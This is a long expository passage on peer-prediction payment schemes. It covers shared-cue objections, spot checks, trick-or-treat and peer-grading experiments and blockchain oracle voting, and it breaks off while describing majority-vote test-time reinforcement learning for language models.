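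Zheng and colleagues also studied what a collector can get players to report. Suppose two players' errors are independent, the collector isn't sure how accurate the players are, and he pays separately for each answer. If a product's quality has three possible levels, he can't get a player to report her estimate of the average quality. This is because players with different beliefs about quality may expect the same answers from their peers, and no payment could then lead them to give different reports.

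He may be able to ask for her probabilities for all three levels instead and calculate the average himself. This works if he knows the prior and if her peers' signals carry enough information to separate the levels. If two levels lead to the same signals among her peers, he can't use their reports to reward her for telling those levels apart.

### When players care about more than the average

The guarantees so far concern average scores, which are what matter to a player whose reward rises in proportion to her score. But rewards often aren't proportional to scores. An employer may pay a bonus only above some threshold, and a student may care only about getting an A. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) showed in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that honesty may not be the best strategy in such cases.

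In one example, correlated agreement uses each of two questions once for the bonus and once for the comparison. The lowest score is −1, which a player gets if her two answers differ and her peer disagrees with both. In the running example, this happens to an honest player about 7% of the time. A player who gives the same answer twice always scores 0, so if she would lose the job for scoring −1, she should do that and ignore the questions.

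Aiming for a high score can have the same effect. The Peer Truth Serum pays for a match in proportion to how rare the answer is. With the 80/20 prior, a match on 0 pays 2.86 and a match on 1 pays 1.54. An honest player earns 1.18 on average, and a player who always says 0 earns 1. But the honest player has only a 16% chance of getting 2.86 on a question, compared with 35% for the player who always says 0.

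Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger property, stochastic dominance. For any target score, honesty must give a player at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy, assuming her peer is honest. One way to achieve this is to convert the score into a chance of winning a lottery with a fixed prize. If scores run from −1 to 1, a score of 0.5 becomes a 75% chance. Only the chance of winning then matters to the player, and honesty maximises it. Miller and colleagues had already suggested lotteries for players who dislike risk.

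A lottery hides most of the information in the score about the player's work. If a plain matching score covers 100 questions, replacing it with a single lottery makes pay ten times less sensitive to effort, relative to its random variation. Running a separate lottery for each small group of questions recovers part of the loss.

For yes-or-no questions, Zhang and colleagues offer a better solution called enforced agreement. The collector decides in advance how many of a player's answers will be 0, say five out of ten. If she reports seven 0s, he changes two randomly chosen ones to 1. He then pays her for plain matches with her peer. Since the number of 0s is fixed, her reports affect only which questions get them. In the 80/20 example, a 0 matches an honest peer 46% of the time on a question where she saw 0, but only 29% of the time where she saw 1. She therefore does best by reporting what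 she saw, which also gives her the best chance of reaching any target score.

In simulations based on real labels for chemical compounds, enforced agreement with a threshold bonus required a smaller payment for a given level of effort than any other method tested. The dominance result doesn't extend to questions with three or more possible answers. It also assumes an honest peer, so we can't use it to predict which equilibrium a group will choose.

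### Paying for contributions to a shared model

Researchers have also applied multi-question payments to federated learning, a form of machine learning in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changes to a server. It is hard to determine at the server whether a change came from careful training or no training at all.

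*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) treats each of the model's parameters as a question of whether its value should go up or down. It then applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, paying for matches on the same parameter and deducting for matches on different ones. It assumes that the questions are categorical, so the server doesn't have to estimate a matrix of correlations for every pair of organisations.

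They tested the method on language models in four fields (general language, finance, medicine and computer code). The categorical condition held in all ten rounds of training in each field. Organisations that submitted honest updates earned the most, those that did no training earned about zero, and those that reversed their changes lost heavily. Under correlated agreement, which they tested for comparison, one organisation that reversed its changes still received its full reward.

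With yes-or-no questions, the two methods differ only in what they count as agreement. A server that estimates the correlations from the reports can learn that one organisation reliably disagrees with the rest, and start paying it for disagreeing. Witt and colleagues' method always pays for matching answers, so it punishes a lone saboteur, but only if most of the others are honest. In the 50/50 running example, if a share *h* of the players are honest and the rest swap their answers, an honest player earns 0.125 × (2*h* − 1) on average, which is a loss when more than half of the players swap.

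## Why shared cues can beat the truth, and what checking costs

Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment stops players from gaining by always answering 1, but they can still gain by basing their answers on a shared cue that varies from question to question, such as neat handwriting. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) made this a general objection to paying for agreement in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*.

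### The argument

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The collector sees only the players' reports.
2. He pays for some kind of correlation between those reports.
3. The players may share a cue that is more strongly correlated between them than their honest signals are.
4. They therefore earn more if they all report the cue than if they are all honest.

Suppose that in the 50/50 running example, both players also see a dot beside each question, which is red half the time and blue half the time and has nothing to do with the right answer. If both say 1 for red and 0 for blue, they match on every question and on half the pairs of different questions, so each earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If both answer honestly, each earns 0.125. If one reports the dot and the other answers honestly, they match half the time both on the same question and on different questions, so each earns nothing.

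Now let a share *x* of a population be honest while everyone else reports the dot. An honest player earns 0.125*x* on average and a player who reports the dot earns 0.5(1 − *x*). Honesty earns more only if

0.125*x* > 0.5 − 0.5*x*, or *x* > 0.8

Honesty therefore spreads only if more than 80% of the population is already honest, the same threshold as against "always say 1" under the plain matching reward. The thresholds are the same because honest players and dot players both say 1 half the time, so everyone's deduction is 0.5 and doesn't affect which strategy earns more.

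Players who report the shared cue earn even more when there are more possible answers. With *C* equally common cue values, one for each answer, they earn 1 − 1/*C*, which is 0.8 for a five-point grade. Gao and colleagues show that honest players whose signals contain any error always earn less than 1 − 1/*C*. Kong's four-question payment has the same weakness, since reporting the dot earns 1/4 on average and honesty earns 1/64. Her proof that honesty is always a best reply assumes that a player's own signal is her only useful information about her peer's report. Lehmann lists a single signal per person among the basic assumptions of peer prediction.

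Gao and colleagues' proof covers every payment rule that works for any group of three or more players and requires no knowledge of how their signals are related. If players would honestly report either of two kinds of signal under such a rule, one kind may earn more than the other. The rule is the same whichever kind the collector wants, so in some possible situation he wants the one that earns less and the other is a cue. When honest signals take effort and the cue takes none, players do better with the cue even if it only earns the same reward, as it does when it has exactly the same statistical pattern as the honest signal.

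This shows that every such payment fails in some situation, but not that it fails in most. How much this matters in practice depends largely on the third premise.

### How easily can a cue win?

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, give an example in which essays may be good or bad, well or badly written, and long or short. The two options in each pair are equally common. Graders judge quality correctly 70% of the time, writing 90% of the time and length every time. The table shows what they would earn under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment scheme for reporting quality, writing or length.

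| What all graders report | Two graders agree on an essay | Average pay | A report matches the essay's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58% | 0.08 | 70% |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 | 74% |
| Length | 100% | 0.50 | 50% |

Writing is a fairly good guide to quality, because 80% of the essays are either good and well written or bad and badly written. A single grader's opinion of the writing even predicts quality slightly better than her opinion of the quality does. But if ten graders vote and a coin toss settles ties, a vote on quality is right about 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for a vote on writing. Graders' errors about quality are independent, so they tend to cancel, but nearly everyone who looks only at the writing will misjudge a well-written bad essay.

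Cues may also take effort to see, which would reduce their appeal. How much depends on the difference in effort between the two signals. In the running example, seeing the dot would have to lower a player's payoff by 0.375 more than getting the honest signal does before honest players were better off. A grader can usually see an essay's length without reading it, so the cue normally takes less effort.

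A collector could also choose peers who notice different things. If equal numbers of players use five unrelated cues, two players share a cue a fifth of the time, so they earn 0.1 on average, less than the 0.125 they would earn if everyone were honest. But a player who becomes honest alone earns nothing, so no one has a reason to switch alone, and if one cue gains a lead, its users start to earn more than the others. In *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020), Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown concede that a large class might not agree on one superficial feature, but suggest that students who combined several features could still arrive at similar grades.

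Players may not know that the others can see the cue, or that they would use it. Suppose a player thinks her peer will report the dot with probability *q* and otherwise be honest. Reporting the dot earns her 0.5*q* and honesty earns her 0.125(1 − *q*), so the dot is better if *q* is above 20%, even if she thinks her peer will probably be honest. Players who learn from their pay don't need to suspect their peers at all. Once more than a fifth of the group uses the cue, anyone who tries it will notice that it earns more than honesty.

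### Paying only for what the cue leaves out

If the collector can see the dots, he can remove their advantage by comparing answers to different questions only when those questions have dots of the same colour. Players who report the dot then match on the comparison questions every time and earn nothing, while honest players still earn 0.125.

Kong and Schoenebeck wanted to do this when the collector can't see the cue. They assume a hierarchy of expertise, in which people who know more, or work harder, can also tell what others would say. For example, when asked which US state is closest to Africa, most people guess Florida. An expert knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will say Florida, so she has the same incentive to lie as the bilingual worker.

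Their mechanism lets a careful grader report both answers. It pays for each level of information separately, and only for what lower levels don't already reveal. She can report an essay's length, writing and quality, but her quality report earns money only if it helps predict another grader's quality report once that grader's reports on length and writing are known.

In the essay example, someone who looks only at length and writing already has about 99% of the information that a careful grader has about her peer's three signals. The payment for each unit of information about quality therefore has to be about 760 times the payment for writing. Kong and Schoenebeck suppose that judging quality takes 5 units of effort for two of the ten graders and 10 units for the other eight. The cheapest payments that work motivate only the first two, and the other eight do best to do nothing.

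The method also works only if players reveal the cue. If they all see the dot but report it as their opinion of quality without disclosing it, the collector can't subtract it and they earn as much as before. A player does best by being honest if she believes that at least one other player is doing the careful work and reporting everything, but players who all expect each other to use the hidden dot have no reason to change.

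Sometimes the collector knows where an obvious cue would come from. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, wanted to reward useful reviews of scientific papers. A review that only repeats the abstract will still overlap with most other reviews, so they used a language model to measure how much a review helps predict another review beyond what the abstract already predicts. On reviews from a machine learning conference, average scores fell when they replaced a human review with one by GPT-4, and fell further with one by GPT-3.5. Both drops were larger than when they did not subtract the abstract. The result may not hold for reviews by newer models, and subtracting the abstract does not remove other cues, such as the fame of the paper's authors.

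### What spot checks can do

A spot check compares a randomly chosen report with the verified truth, so the collector no longer relies only on reports. Suppose the prior is 50/50 and the collector checks a share *p* of reports. He pays 1 for each checked report that is correct and uses the plain matching reward for the rest.

If everyone else always says 1, a lone honest player is right on 75% of the checked questions and matches her peer on half of the others. She earns

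0.75*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.25*p*

If she always says 1 too, she is right on half of the checked questions and matches on all the others:

0.5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.5*p*

Honesty earns more only if 0.75*p* is greater than 0.5, so the collector has to check more than two thirds of the reports. The many-question payment doesn't lower this threshold if players can see the dot. When everyone else reports the dot, an honest player earns 0.75*p* and a player who also reports the dot earns 0.5, so the threshold is again two thirds.

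Less checking is enough if part of the population is already honest.

| Share already honest | Checking needed for honesty to earn more than "always say 1" |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 67% |
| 50% | more than 43% |
| 70% | more than 20% |
| above 80% | none |

Spot checks therefore reduce the initial share of honest players needed for truthful reporting to win, but a small amount of checking reduces it only slightly. Checking 10% of reports lowers it from 80% to about 76%.

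If the collector instead pays a flat amount *W* for each unchecked report, an honest player earns 0.75*p* + *W*(1 − *p*), and one who always says 1 earns 0.5*p* + *W*(1 − *p*). The flat payment is the same for both, so honesty earns 0.25*p* more, whatever the other players do. If looking at the signal costs nothing, any checking is enough to make honesty the better choice. If looking costs 0.05, the collector has to check more than 20% of reports.

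Even when the collector checks every report, a player can have a reason to misreport what she sees. With the 80/20 prior, a player who sees 0 still thinks the state is more likely to be 1, so if each correct report earns 1, she has a reason to say 1. The collector can correct this by paying more for the rarer answer. If a correct 1 earns 1, honesty is best when a correct 0 earns between 1.33 and 12.

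### Can an agreement reward make checking less effective?

Gao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a collector who checks some reports needs at least as many checks with an agreement reward as without one. They compared two schemes that pay the same for checked reports. For unchecked reports, one scheme rewards agreement through peer prediction and the other pays a flat amount.

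Their theorem's main condition is that if nobody checked anything and honest signals took no effort, reporting the cue would be an equilibrium that paid at least as much as honesty. When this holds, making honesty the highest-paying equilibrium under the first scheme takes at least as much checking as making it each player's best choice under the second, however much effort honest signals take. The second guarantee is also stronger, since it holds even if everyone else is lazy.

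The proof considers two ways to make honesty the highest-paying equilibrium. The collector could check enough that players would no longer stay in the lazy equilibrium, but a player who leaves it gives up the reward for matching her peers, so he has to compensate her for that as well as for her effort. Or he could leave the lazy equilibrium in place and check enough to make honesty pay more, but he first has to make up the amount by which the lazy equilibrium already pays more.

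With an effort cost of 0.05, the running example gives these figures for plain matching and "always say 1":

| Aim | Checking needed |
|---|---|
| Break up the lazy equilibrium | more than 73% |
| Make honesty pay more than the lazy equilibrium | more than 68% |
| Make honesty best for each player, with flat pay for unchecked reports | more than 20% |

Gao and colleagues confirmed that the condition holds for payments from twelve earlier papers, assuming that the players share a free, noiseless cue whose values are equally common. These include Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments and several that use players' predictions. They also say that a peer grading system with flat pay for unchecked grades worked well in a large class over three years. Their comparison covers only how often the collector checks, not how much he pays the players.

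### Spot check equivalence

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, disputed the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. They rate a payment scheme by the share of tasks the collector would have to check against the truth to motivate the same effort at the same cost. A scheme with a spot check equivalence of 0.4 works as well as checking 40% of tasks and ignoring the rest.

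In a simulation, 50 workers each labelled 50 items, with error rates taken from a real crowdsourcing task. Each worker's pay rose with the number of colleagues they outscored. When workers made a moderately high effort, correlated agreement did slightly worse than checking half the tasks, and plain matching did better than checking 60%. At low effort, all the peer-based payments did much worse, because a worker can't earn much by agreeing with people who are mostly guessing.

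These figures are little help in predicting which equilibrium workers would choose, because the simulation assumes that workers report what they see and that a lazy worker's errors are random and independent of everyone else's. Plain matching does well partly because no simulated worker always gives the same answer. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, found a related trade-off in simulated and real peer grading. The payments that best tracked the quality of students' work were also highly vulnerable to strategic reports.

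Xu and colleagues give three reasons why their results differ from those of Gao and colleagues:

- *The form of the payment.* Gao and colleagues add up separate payments for each task, whereas Xu and colleagues rank the workers and pay by rank, which usually motivates effort more cheaply.
- *The size of the payment.* Gao and colleagues fix the reward for a checked report. If a correct report earned 10 instead of 1 in the running example, the collector could check just over 2% of reports with flat pay. Breaking up the lazy equilibrium under plain matching would take just over 18%.
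- *The cue.* Gao and colleagues assume that all lazy players see exactly the same thing.

The second reason weakens any claim about how much checking a collector needs, but in this example the flat payment still needs less checking. The third is more important. Xu and colleagues say that the theorem's condition amounts to assuming that peer prediction has a spot check equivalence of zero, so the result is no surprise. That is a little unfair, since Gao and colleagues derived the condition for existing payments from the presence of a cue rather than simply assuming it. The two results are compatible because Gao and colleagues' result describes workers who share a cue, while Xu and colleagues' describes workers who don't.

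Xu and colleagues accept that the objection may still be very strong, because signals that take little effort to judge are common. They give the example of people who label the answers of language models. It is much easier to judge whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true, and labellers who rely on how an answer sounds may lead models to make things up.

### Checking fewer answers

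Even flat pay can be expensive for a large crowd. If the collector has to check 20% of reports, he checks 2,000 out of 10,000 and 20,000 out of 100,000. He also has to keep the checks unpredictable. If he gives many people the same few questions with known answers, they can work out together which questions those are and be careful only on them.

*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) shows that the collector can save work by letting the chance of a check depend on the report. In the paper's model, the check is a teaching assistant's opinion, which is as noisy as a student's. A student earns a reward only if the assistant checks the grade she gave and agrees with it.

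With the 80/20 prior, checking every report at the same rate can't make honesty the best strategy in this model. Even if the assistant checks everything, a student who sees 0 expects the assistant to say 1. Checking 0s more often can fix this, because the higher chance of a check makes up for the lower chance that a 0 matches the assistant's opinion. Suppose the reward is 1 and looking at the work takes effort worth 0.01. If the assistant checks 10% of reports of 1 and 18% of reports of 0, honesty is best whatever the other students do. An honest student earns 0.0655 after subtracting her effort, compared with 0.065 for always saying 1 and 0.063 for always saying 0.

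Another solution is to have workers check one another. de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, arrange the workers in a tree, with a supervisor the collector trusts at the top. The supervisor repeats one task from each worker on the first level, each of those workers shares one task with each worker below them, and so on. Workers lose money if they disagree with the person above them on the shared task, and they don't know which task that is. With ten people below each person and four levels of workers, the supervisor does only ten tasks for a workforce of 11,110.

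The supervisor is reliable, so the first level does best by being accurate. The second level then has accurate superiors, so it also does best by being accurate, and so on down the tree. If the penalty is large enough, accurate work is the only equilibrium. A shared cue doesn't change this, because nobody's pay depends on matching people at the same level or below.

The incentive to be honest can stay constant below the second level. In the 50/50 running example, the supervisor checks a first-level worker against the truth. She is right 75% of the time if she is honest and 50% if she reports the dot, so honesty gives her a lead of 0.25. A second-level worker agrees with an honest superior 62.5% of the time if she is honest and 50% if she reports the dot, so her lead is 0.125. The lead stays at 0.125 on every level below that.

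Workers have to know which level they are on. If they don't, each one sees only a tiny chance that the supervisor will check her, about 0.1% in the tree of 11,110 workers. Giving the same answer to everything then becomes an equilibrium again, and it takes less effort than being accurate. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that telling workers their level prevents this, even if they don't know who is above or below them.

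They also allow for some careless or unskilled workers, as long as workers are good enough on average. But each worker has to trust that the person above her is probably doing the job. Zarkoob and colleagues doubt that this trust is safe to rely on in a classroom, where some students will almost certainly make no effort. A student who suspects that the person above her hasn't read the essay has less reason to read it herself.

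## What people do when they are paid to agree

In most real settings, nobody can tell whether someone who gives the popular answer believes it or is only trying to match other people's answers. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by handing out the signals themselves, as Gao, Mao and colleagues did in *Trick or Treat* (2014), the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction payment.

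### The trick-or-treat experiment

Players imagined they were children visiting a house on Halloween. The house was equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets were M&M's and the rest were gummy bears, or type B, where 70% were M&M's. Each child secretly received one sweet from the same house. A clown then asked the children which sweet they had and paid each child based on that child's claim and the others' claims. A player with a gummy bear should think there is a 66% chance that another player has one too. For a player with an M&M, the chance that another player also has one is 59%.

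In total, 1,988 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, played 861 games. Each had to pass a quiz on the rules and could take part only once. In four of the five versions, players stayed in the same group for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of the group's earlier claims. Each player earned $1 plus a bonus equal to their average reward per round.

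The first four versions used the kind of payments Jurca and Faltings designed, so honesty was always an equilibrium. The fifth paid a flat fee.

| Payment | Group size | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all give the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven matching | 3 | $0.91 | $1.50 for M&M's, $1.20 for gummy bears |
| Even matching | 3 | $0.98 | $1.50 for either |
| Constant answers unstable | 4 | $0.90 | $0.80, and anyone who switches gets $0.90 |
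| Constant answers badly paid | 4 | $0.50 | $0.15 |
| Flat fee | 1 | $0.90 | $0.90 |

A player who gets M&M's and says so may be honest, or may say "M&M's" every time. Gao, Mao and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of something unseen that changes over time, to tell these apart. They assumed that each player follows one of four strategies in any round and occasionally switches. Each strategy consists of two probabilities, the chance that the player says "M&M's" after getting M&M's and the chance that the player says it after getting gummy bears. These would be 100% and 0% for an honest player, and 100% and 100% for a player who always says "M&M's".

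The researchers estimated the four strategies from the data, and most came out close to a simple rule. Under uneven matching, for instance, one was 99% and 4%, and another was 100% and 99%. They then estimated which strategy each player was using in each round, and checked whether everyone in a game was playing the same equilibrium. A simpler method, which only compared claims with what each equilibrium would produce, gave almost identical results.

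| Payment | Games that ended in the truthful equilibrium | Games that ended in an uninformative equilibrium | Players honest throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven matching | about 5% | about 46% on "M&M's" | about 15% |
| Even matching | under 4% | 36% on "gummy bears" | not given |
| Constant answers unstable | none | 11% on random answers, under 5% on a fixed three-to-one split | 20% |
| Constant answers badly paid | none | under 2% | 16% |
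| Flat fee | – | – | about 67% |

The theory of learning populations would predict the first two results, because both populations started far outside the truthful basin of attraction. Under uneven matching, if everyone who isn't honest says "M&M's", honest players earn more only when over 79% of players are honest, and 16% were honest at the start. Under even matching, if everyone who isn't honest says "gummy bears", the threshold is 85%, and 32% were honest at the start.

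Under even matching, players earned the same whichever sweet they all reported every time, which Gao, Mao and colleagues had hoped would make it harder to settle on one. But 55% of the sweets were gummy bears, and that small majority was enough to make one answer stand out. In the exit survey, players said they had deliberately coordinated on the more common sweet.

The other two peer-based payments kept players away from constant answers but didn't make them honest. When constant answers were unstable, more than half of the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the complicated payments rewarded.

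When constant answers paid poorly, players earned $0.57 on average, more than the $0.50 they would have earned by all being honest. Players can beat the honest payoff without playing another equilibrium. If all four ignore their sweets and say "M&M's" 70% of the time, each earns about $0.60. This isn't an equilibrium, because any one of them could earn more by saying "M&M's" every time, so a designer who compared only the payoffs of equilibria would miss it.

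### Was it a fair test of honesty?

Two thirds of the players paid a flat fee were honest in every round, although they had no financial reason to be. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that honesty was easiest, and that seeing a table of payments prompts people to look for a strategy that pays more. They conclude that peer prediction may do harm when answering honestly takes about as much effort as answering strategically.

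Kong and colleagues object that reporting a sweet takes little effort. The usual drawback of a flat fee, that it doesn't reward care, therefore hardly mattered here. They also point out that players learned the payoffs but heard nothing about the truthful equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor would encourage people to tell the truth. The tutorial instead stressed that players could claim either sweet and that the clown couldn't check, because Mechanical Turk workers often expect punishment for wrong answers.

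Unlike players in the other versions, those on the flat fee played alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payment from the effect of watching other people. The groups were also fixed, and players who meet the same partners 20 times can learn their habits. Gao, Mao and colleagues recommend mixing the groups after every round in future tests.

The experiment is still the best evidence on which equilibrium people choose, because the researchers knew every signal. It applies most directly to people who study the payments closely and have no other reason to be honest.

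An earlier survey had a more encouraging result. John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists anonymously whether they had engaged in questionable research practices. Gao, Mao and colleagues report that more of them admitted doing so under the Bayesian Truth Serum than in a control group. The psychologists had heard that the scoring rewarded truthful answers, which is the kind of encouragement Kong and colleagues have in mind. But nobody knew what the respondents had done, so the survey can't show that the extra admissions were true.

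### Paying students to grade each other

Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca (2016), in *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, tested three ways of giving students bonus points for grading quizzes in an artificial intelligence course at EPFL, a Swiss university. The schemes were a flat reward, plain matching, and a version of the Peer Truth Serum, which gives a larger reward for matching on a rarer answer. Three groups of students rotated through the schemes, using each once. Teaching assistants also graded the quizzes as a check, and the table shows how often students disagreed with them on the third quiz.

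| Reward | Students | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Peer Truth Serum | 16 | 6.88% |
| Plain matching | 16 | 10.48% |
| Flat reward | 14 | 11.98% |

The serum's lead over each of the other two schemes was statistically significant, though only just against the flat reward (*p* = 0.0497). The first two quizzes showed no significant differences. For the third quiz, Radanovic and colleagues had each student grade ten answers instead of four, which may have made the effect easier to detect. One positive result in three quizzes, with 46 students, is modest evidence that the serum helps.

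Error rates this low rule out constant answers in all three groups, including the one paid for plain matching. But the students had the correct solutions in front of them, so the truth was easy to find and an obvious choice to match on. They also had little chance to learn what other strategies might pay. Burrell and Schoenebeck note that the experiment doesn't show whether the serum made students less strategic or just more careful.

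*Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos, 2015) describes a US university class in which 83 students graded one another on 27 homework assignments. Each student graded five pieces of work per assignment, and part of their own grade depended on how close their grades came to the consensus. The early assignments were easy, and much of the work deserved full marks. As the course went on, more and more students gave full marks to everything, and by the 13th assignment 60% were doing so. Work with obvious flaws got high grades, and students who graded carefully got low marks for their grading because they disagreed with the rest.

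It looks very much as if the students moved from grading honestly to always giving full marks. The easy start helps explain why they settled on full marks, which were already common and often correct, and so were the safest guess about what others would say. The share of full marks fell sharply between the 13th and 14th assignments, after the instructor announced a penalty for this behaviour, but the penalty didn't work and students went back to inflating grades.

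Besides the reward for agreeing, students had another reason to grade generously, since everyone got a top grade for their own homework if the whole class did so. The case shows that a class can end up giving every piece of homework the same grade, but not how much the agreement reward contributed.

De Alfaro and colleagues later let instructors and teaching assistants grade some of the work and compare students' grades with their own. Before the change, 24.3% of students in the larger classes on the same software gave full marks to everything they graded. On the 31 assignments that used the new option, 11.3% did. Of the top grades that instructors checked, 73% were within 10% of the instructor's own grade, so many of the remaining top grades were deserved. Instructors chose whether to use the option, and those who did may have differed in other ways, but the theory of spot checks would lead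 us to expect such a fall.

The same researchers doubt that students would agree on a cue unrelated to quality. They say nobody has seen such collusion on their system. Students would have to arrange it in advance, and those whose work got low grades would object. This is a good reason to doubt that students would use an arbitrary code, but a weaker reason to rule out neat writing or length, which graders can use without arranging anything.

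A small pilot suggests that people can often guess a consensus from a quick look. Lyon, Lev and Mattei (2026), in *PeerBTS*, describe an academic workshop where 60 reviewers wrote very short first assessments and predicted the average score each paper would get. Their predictions were off by an average of 0.69 points on a five-point scale. It is hard to judge this error without knowing how widely the final scores varied. But if a reviewer can predict the consensus this way, an agreement reward gives her little reason to read further. It may even penalize her for doing so. In Lyon and colleagues' example, a reviewer who finds a fatal error in a proof does better to ignore it if she expects the others to miss it.

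Researchers can also apply a payment rule to grades that students have already given. Burrell and Schoenebeck did this with about 10,900 peer grades from four semesters of an algorithms course. Simple rules, such as paying students for closeness to the average grade, were among those that tracked accuracy well but were easy to game, for instance by moving each grade part of the way towards the usual one. The students had never faced these rules, so their grades show how well a rule measures accuracy when people aren't responding to it, but not what equilibrium people would reach if they were.

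### Useful but obvious labels

The ESP game falls between these successes and failures. Its players could have matched by all typing "a", but the words they agreed on mostly described the images. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people 20 images with the words that players had agreed on for each. On average, these people said they would use 85% of an image's words to describe it to someone who couldn't see it, and that only 1.7% had nothing to do with it.

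The players, however, were typing what they expected a stranger to type, and Weber, Robertson and Vojnović's program could often guess their words without seeing the picture. Jain and Parkes reached a similar conclusion from a theoretical model, in which players who want to match as early as possible do best to think only of common words and type the most common ones first. The taboo list steered players away from words that others had already used, but they often typed synonyms instead.

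This resembles the common-knowledge equilibrium in which players label a dachshund just "dog". Anyone can rule out an equilibrium in which players give the same answer for every picture by comparing the labels with the pictures. Finding out what players noticed but chose not to type is much harder, so we can't tell from the labels how much information the reward suppressed.

### Paying voters to match the majority

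Blockchain voting systems use the same kind of reward to decide where money goes, which gives people a reason to interfere. Buterin recognized when he proposed SchellingCoin in 2014 that rewarding the middle half of answers leaves room for small lies. If many voters would profit from a slightly higher price, each can report a little above the true price and still land in the middle half. Others who expect this will raise their own answers to stay with the group, so whether the lie succeeds depends on whether voters expect it to.

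A year later, Buterin described a stronger attack, which he credited to Andrew Miller. Suppose voters choose between "rain" and "no rain", and each gets 1 for voting with the majority and 0 otherwise. It rained, but a briber wants "no rain" to win. He promises to pay 1.1 to everyone who votes "no rain", but only if "rain" wins.

| | "Rain" wins | "No rain" wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote "rain" | 1 | 0 |
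| Vote "no rain" | 1.1 | 1 |

The bribe makes voting "no rain" pay more whatever the others do. If all the voters choose the higher payment, "no rain" wins, the system pays them as usual, and the briber owes nothing. The false answer is now the only equilibrium, whereas without the bribe it is one of two, and voters have no particular reason to expect it.

The briber does have to convince voters that he would pay, which he can do by locking the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically. With 101 voters, he has to lock up 55 tokens, enough to pay 50 people if "rain" wins by a single vote. Making voters risk a stake raises the bribe he has to promise but doesn't stop him from bribing them. If the majority gains 10 tokens each and the minority loses 10, he has to promise each voter a little over 20 tokens instead of a little over 1, and he still pays nothing if he succeeds.

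The attack can fail if enough voters care about something besides the payment. Some may refuse on principle. Voters also own the system's tokens, which could lose most of their value if the system became known for false rulings. But a single vote rarely changes the result, so a voter who cares only about her own wealth has little reason to refuse the bribe.

Kleros, the online court, relies partly on appeals. A party who thinks a ruling is wrong can pay for a new jury with twice as many jurors plus one, so a case that starts with three jurors can go to seven, then 15, then 31. The final ruling determines which jurors gain or lose tokens, including the first three. A juror in the first round should therefore vote for what she expects the last jury to say, rather than what she expects the other two jurors to say. Appeals also make bribery more expensive, because a briber who wins over three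 jurors may then face 31.

An appeal still compares votes only with other votes. If jurors in the smaller juries expect a large jury to accept a falsehood, they do best to vote for it too. Appeals help if a larger jury is more likely to settle on the truth, which is plausible when the first ruling was a fluke or the result of a small bribe. They help much less if the false answer stands out to everyone.

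On UMA, which settles disputes for Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If the dispute continues, UMA's token holders vote. Those who have staked more tokens get more weight, and those in the minority lose a small part of their stake. Most answers never reach a vote, so even a large number of undisputed results is weak evidence of how voters behave. The threat of a vote may keep proposers honest, but only if they expect the voters to choose the truth.

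### Disputes on Polymarket

One case from June 2026 depended on the meaning of the word "permanent". Traders had bet $345 million on a market about a peace deal with Iran, and the market's terms required a permanent peace. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that the parties had reached an interim agreement and that it was unclear whether this was enough. One could argue for paying out because there was an agreement, or against it because an interim agreement is by nature not permanent.

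A voter earns the reward by matching the majority, whether or not the majority is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that the strict reading is correct, but a 60% chance that most of the other votes will go to the loose one. If she cares only about the reward, she should vote for the loose reading, just as a voter who sincerely prefers it would. The blockchain records votes but not beliefs, so even a lopsided result could come from either honest agreement or voters guessing how others would vote.

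The following month, Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reported a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling bets is open to manipulation. Polymarket was then trying to return to the US market, and according to AP's *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (2026), it wanted to persuade regulators and customers that its new American business was more disciplined. The allegation is only one side's case, and a process can be open to manipulation without anyone having manipulated a particular vote. To show that voters had settled on a falsehood, the plaintiffs would need evidence from outside the vote, such as an undisputed fact that contradicts the result, or messages in which voters discuss what they really think.

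## How majority-vote training locks in an answer

Nobody could see what Polymarket's voters really believed, but researchers can ask a language model questions whose answers they know, count how often it gives each answer, and measure how those counts change when they reward agreement.

### One round of training

Zuo and colleagues call their method test-time reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs that earned a reward become more likely, and "test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. One round has five steps:

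1. The model answers the same question 64 times. It samples its words at random, so both the reasoning and the final answer can vary.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and finds the most common one.
3. Every attempt with that answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0.
4. The program keeps 32 of the attempts and updates the model's parameters, so that the rewarded attempts become more likely and the others less likely.
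5. The updated model answers again, and its new answers decide the next vote.

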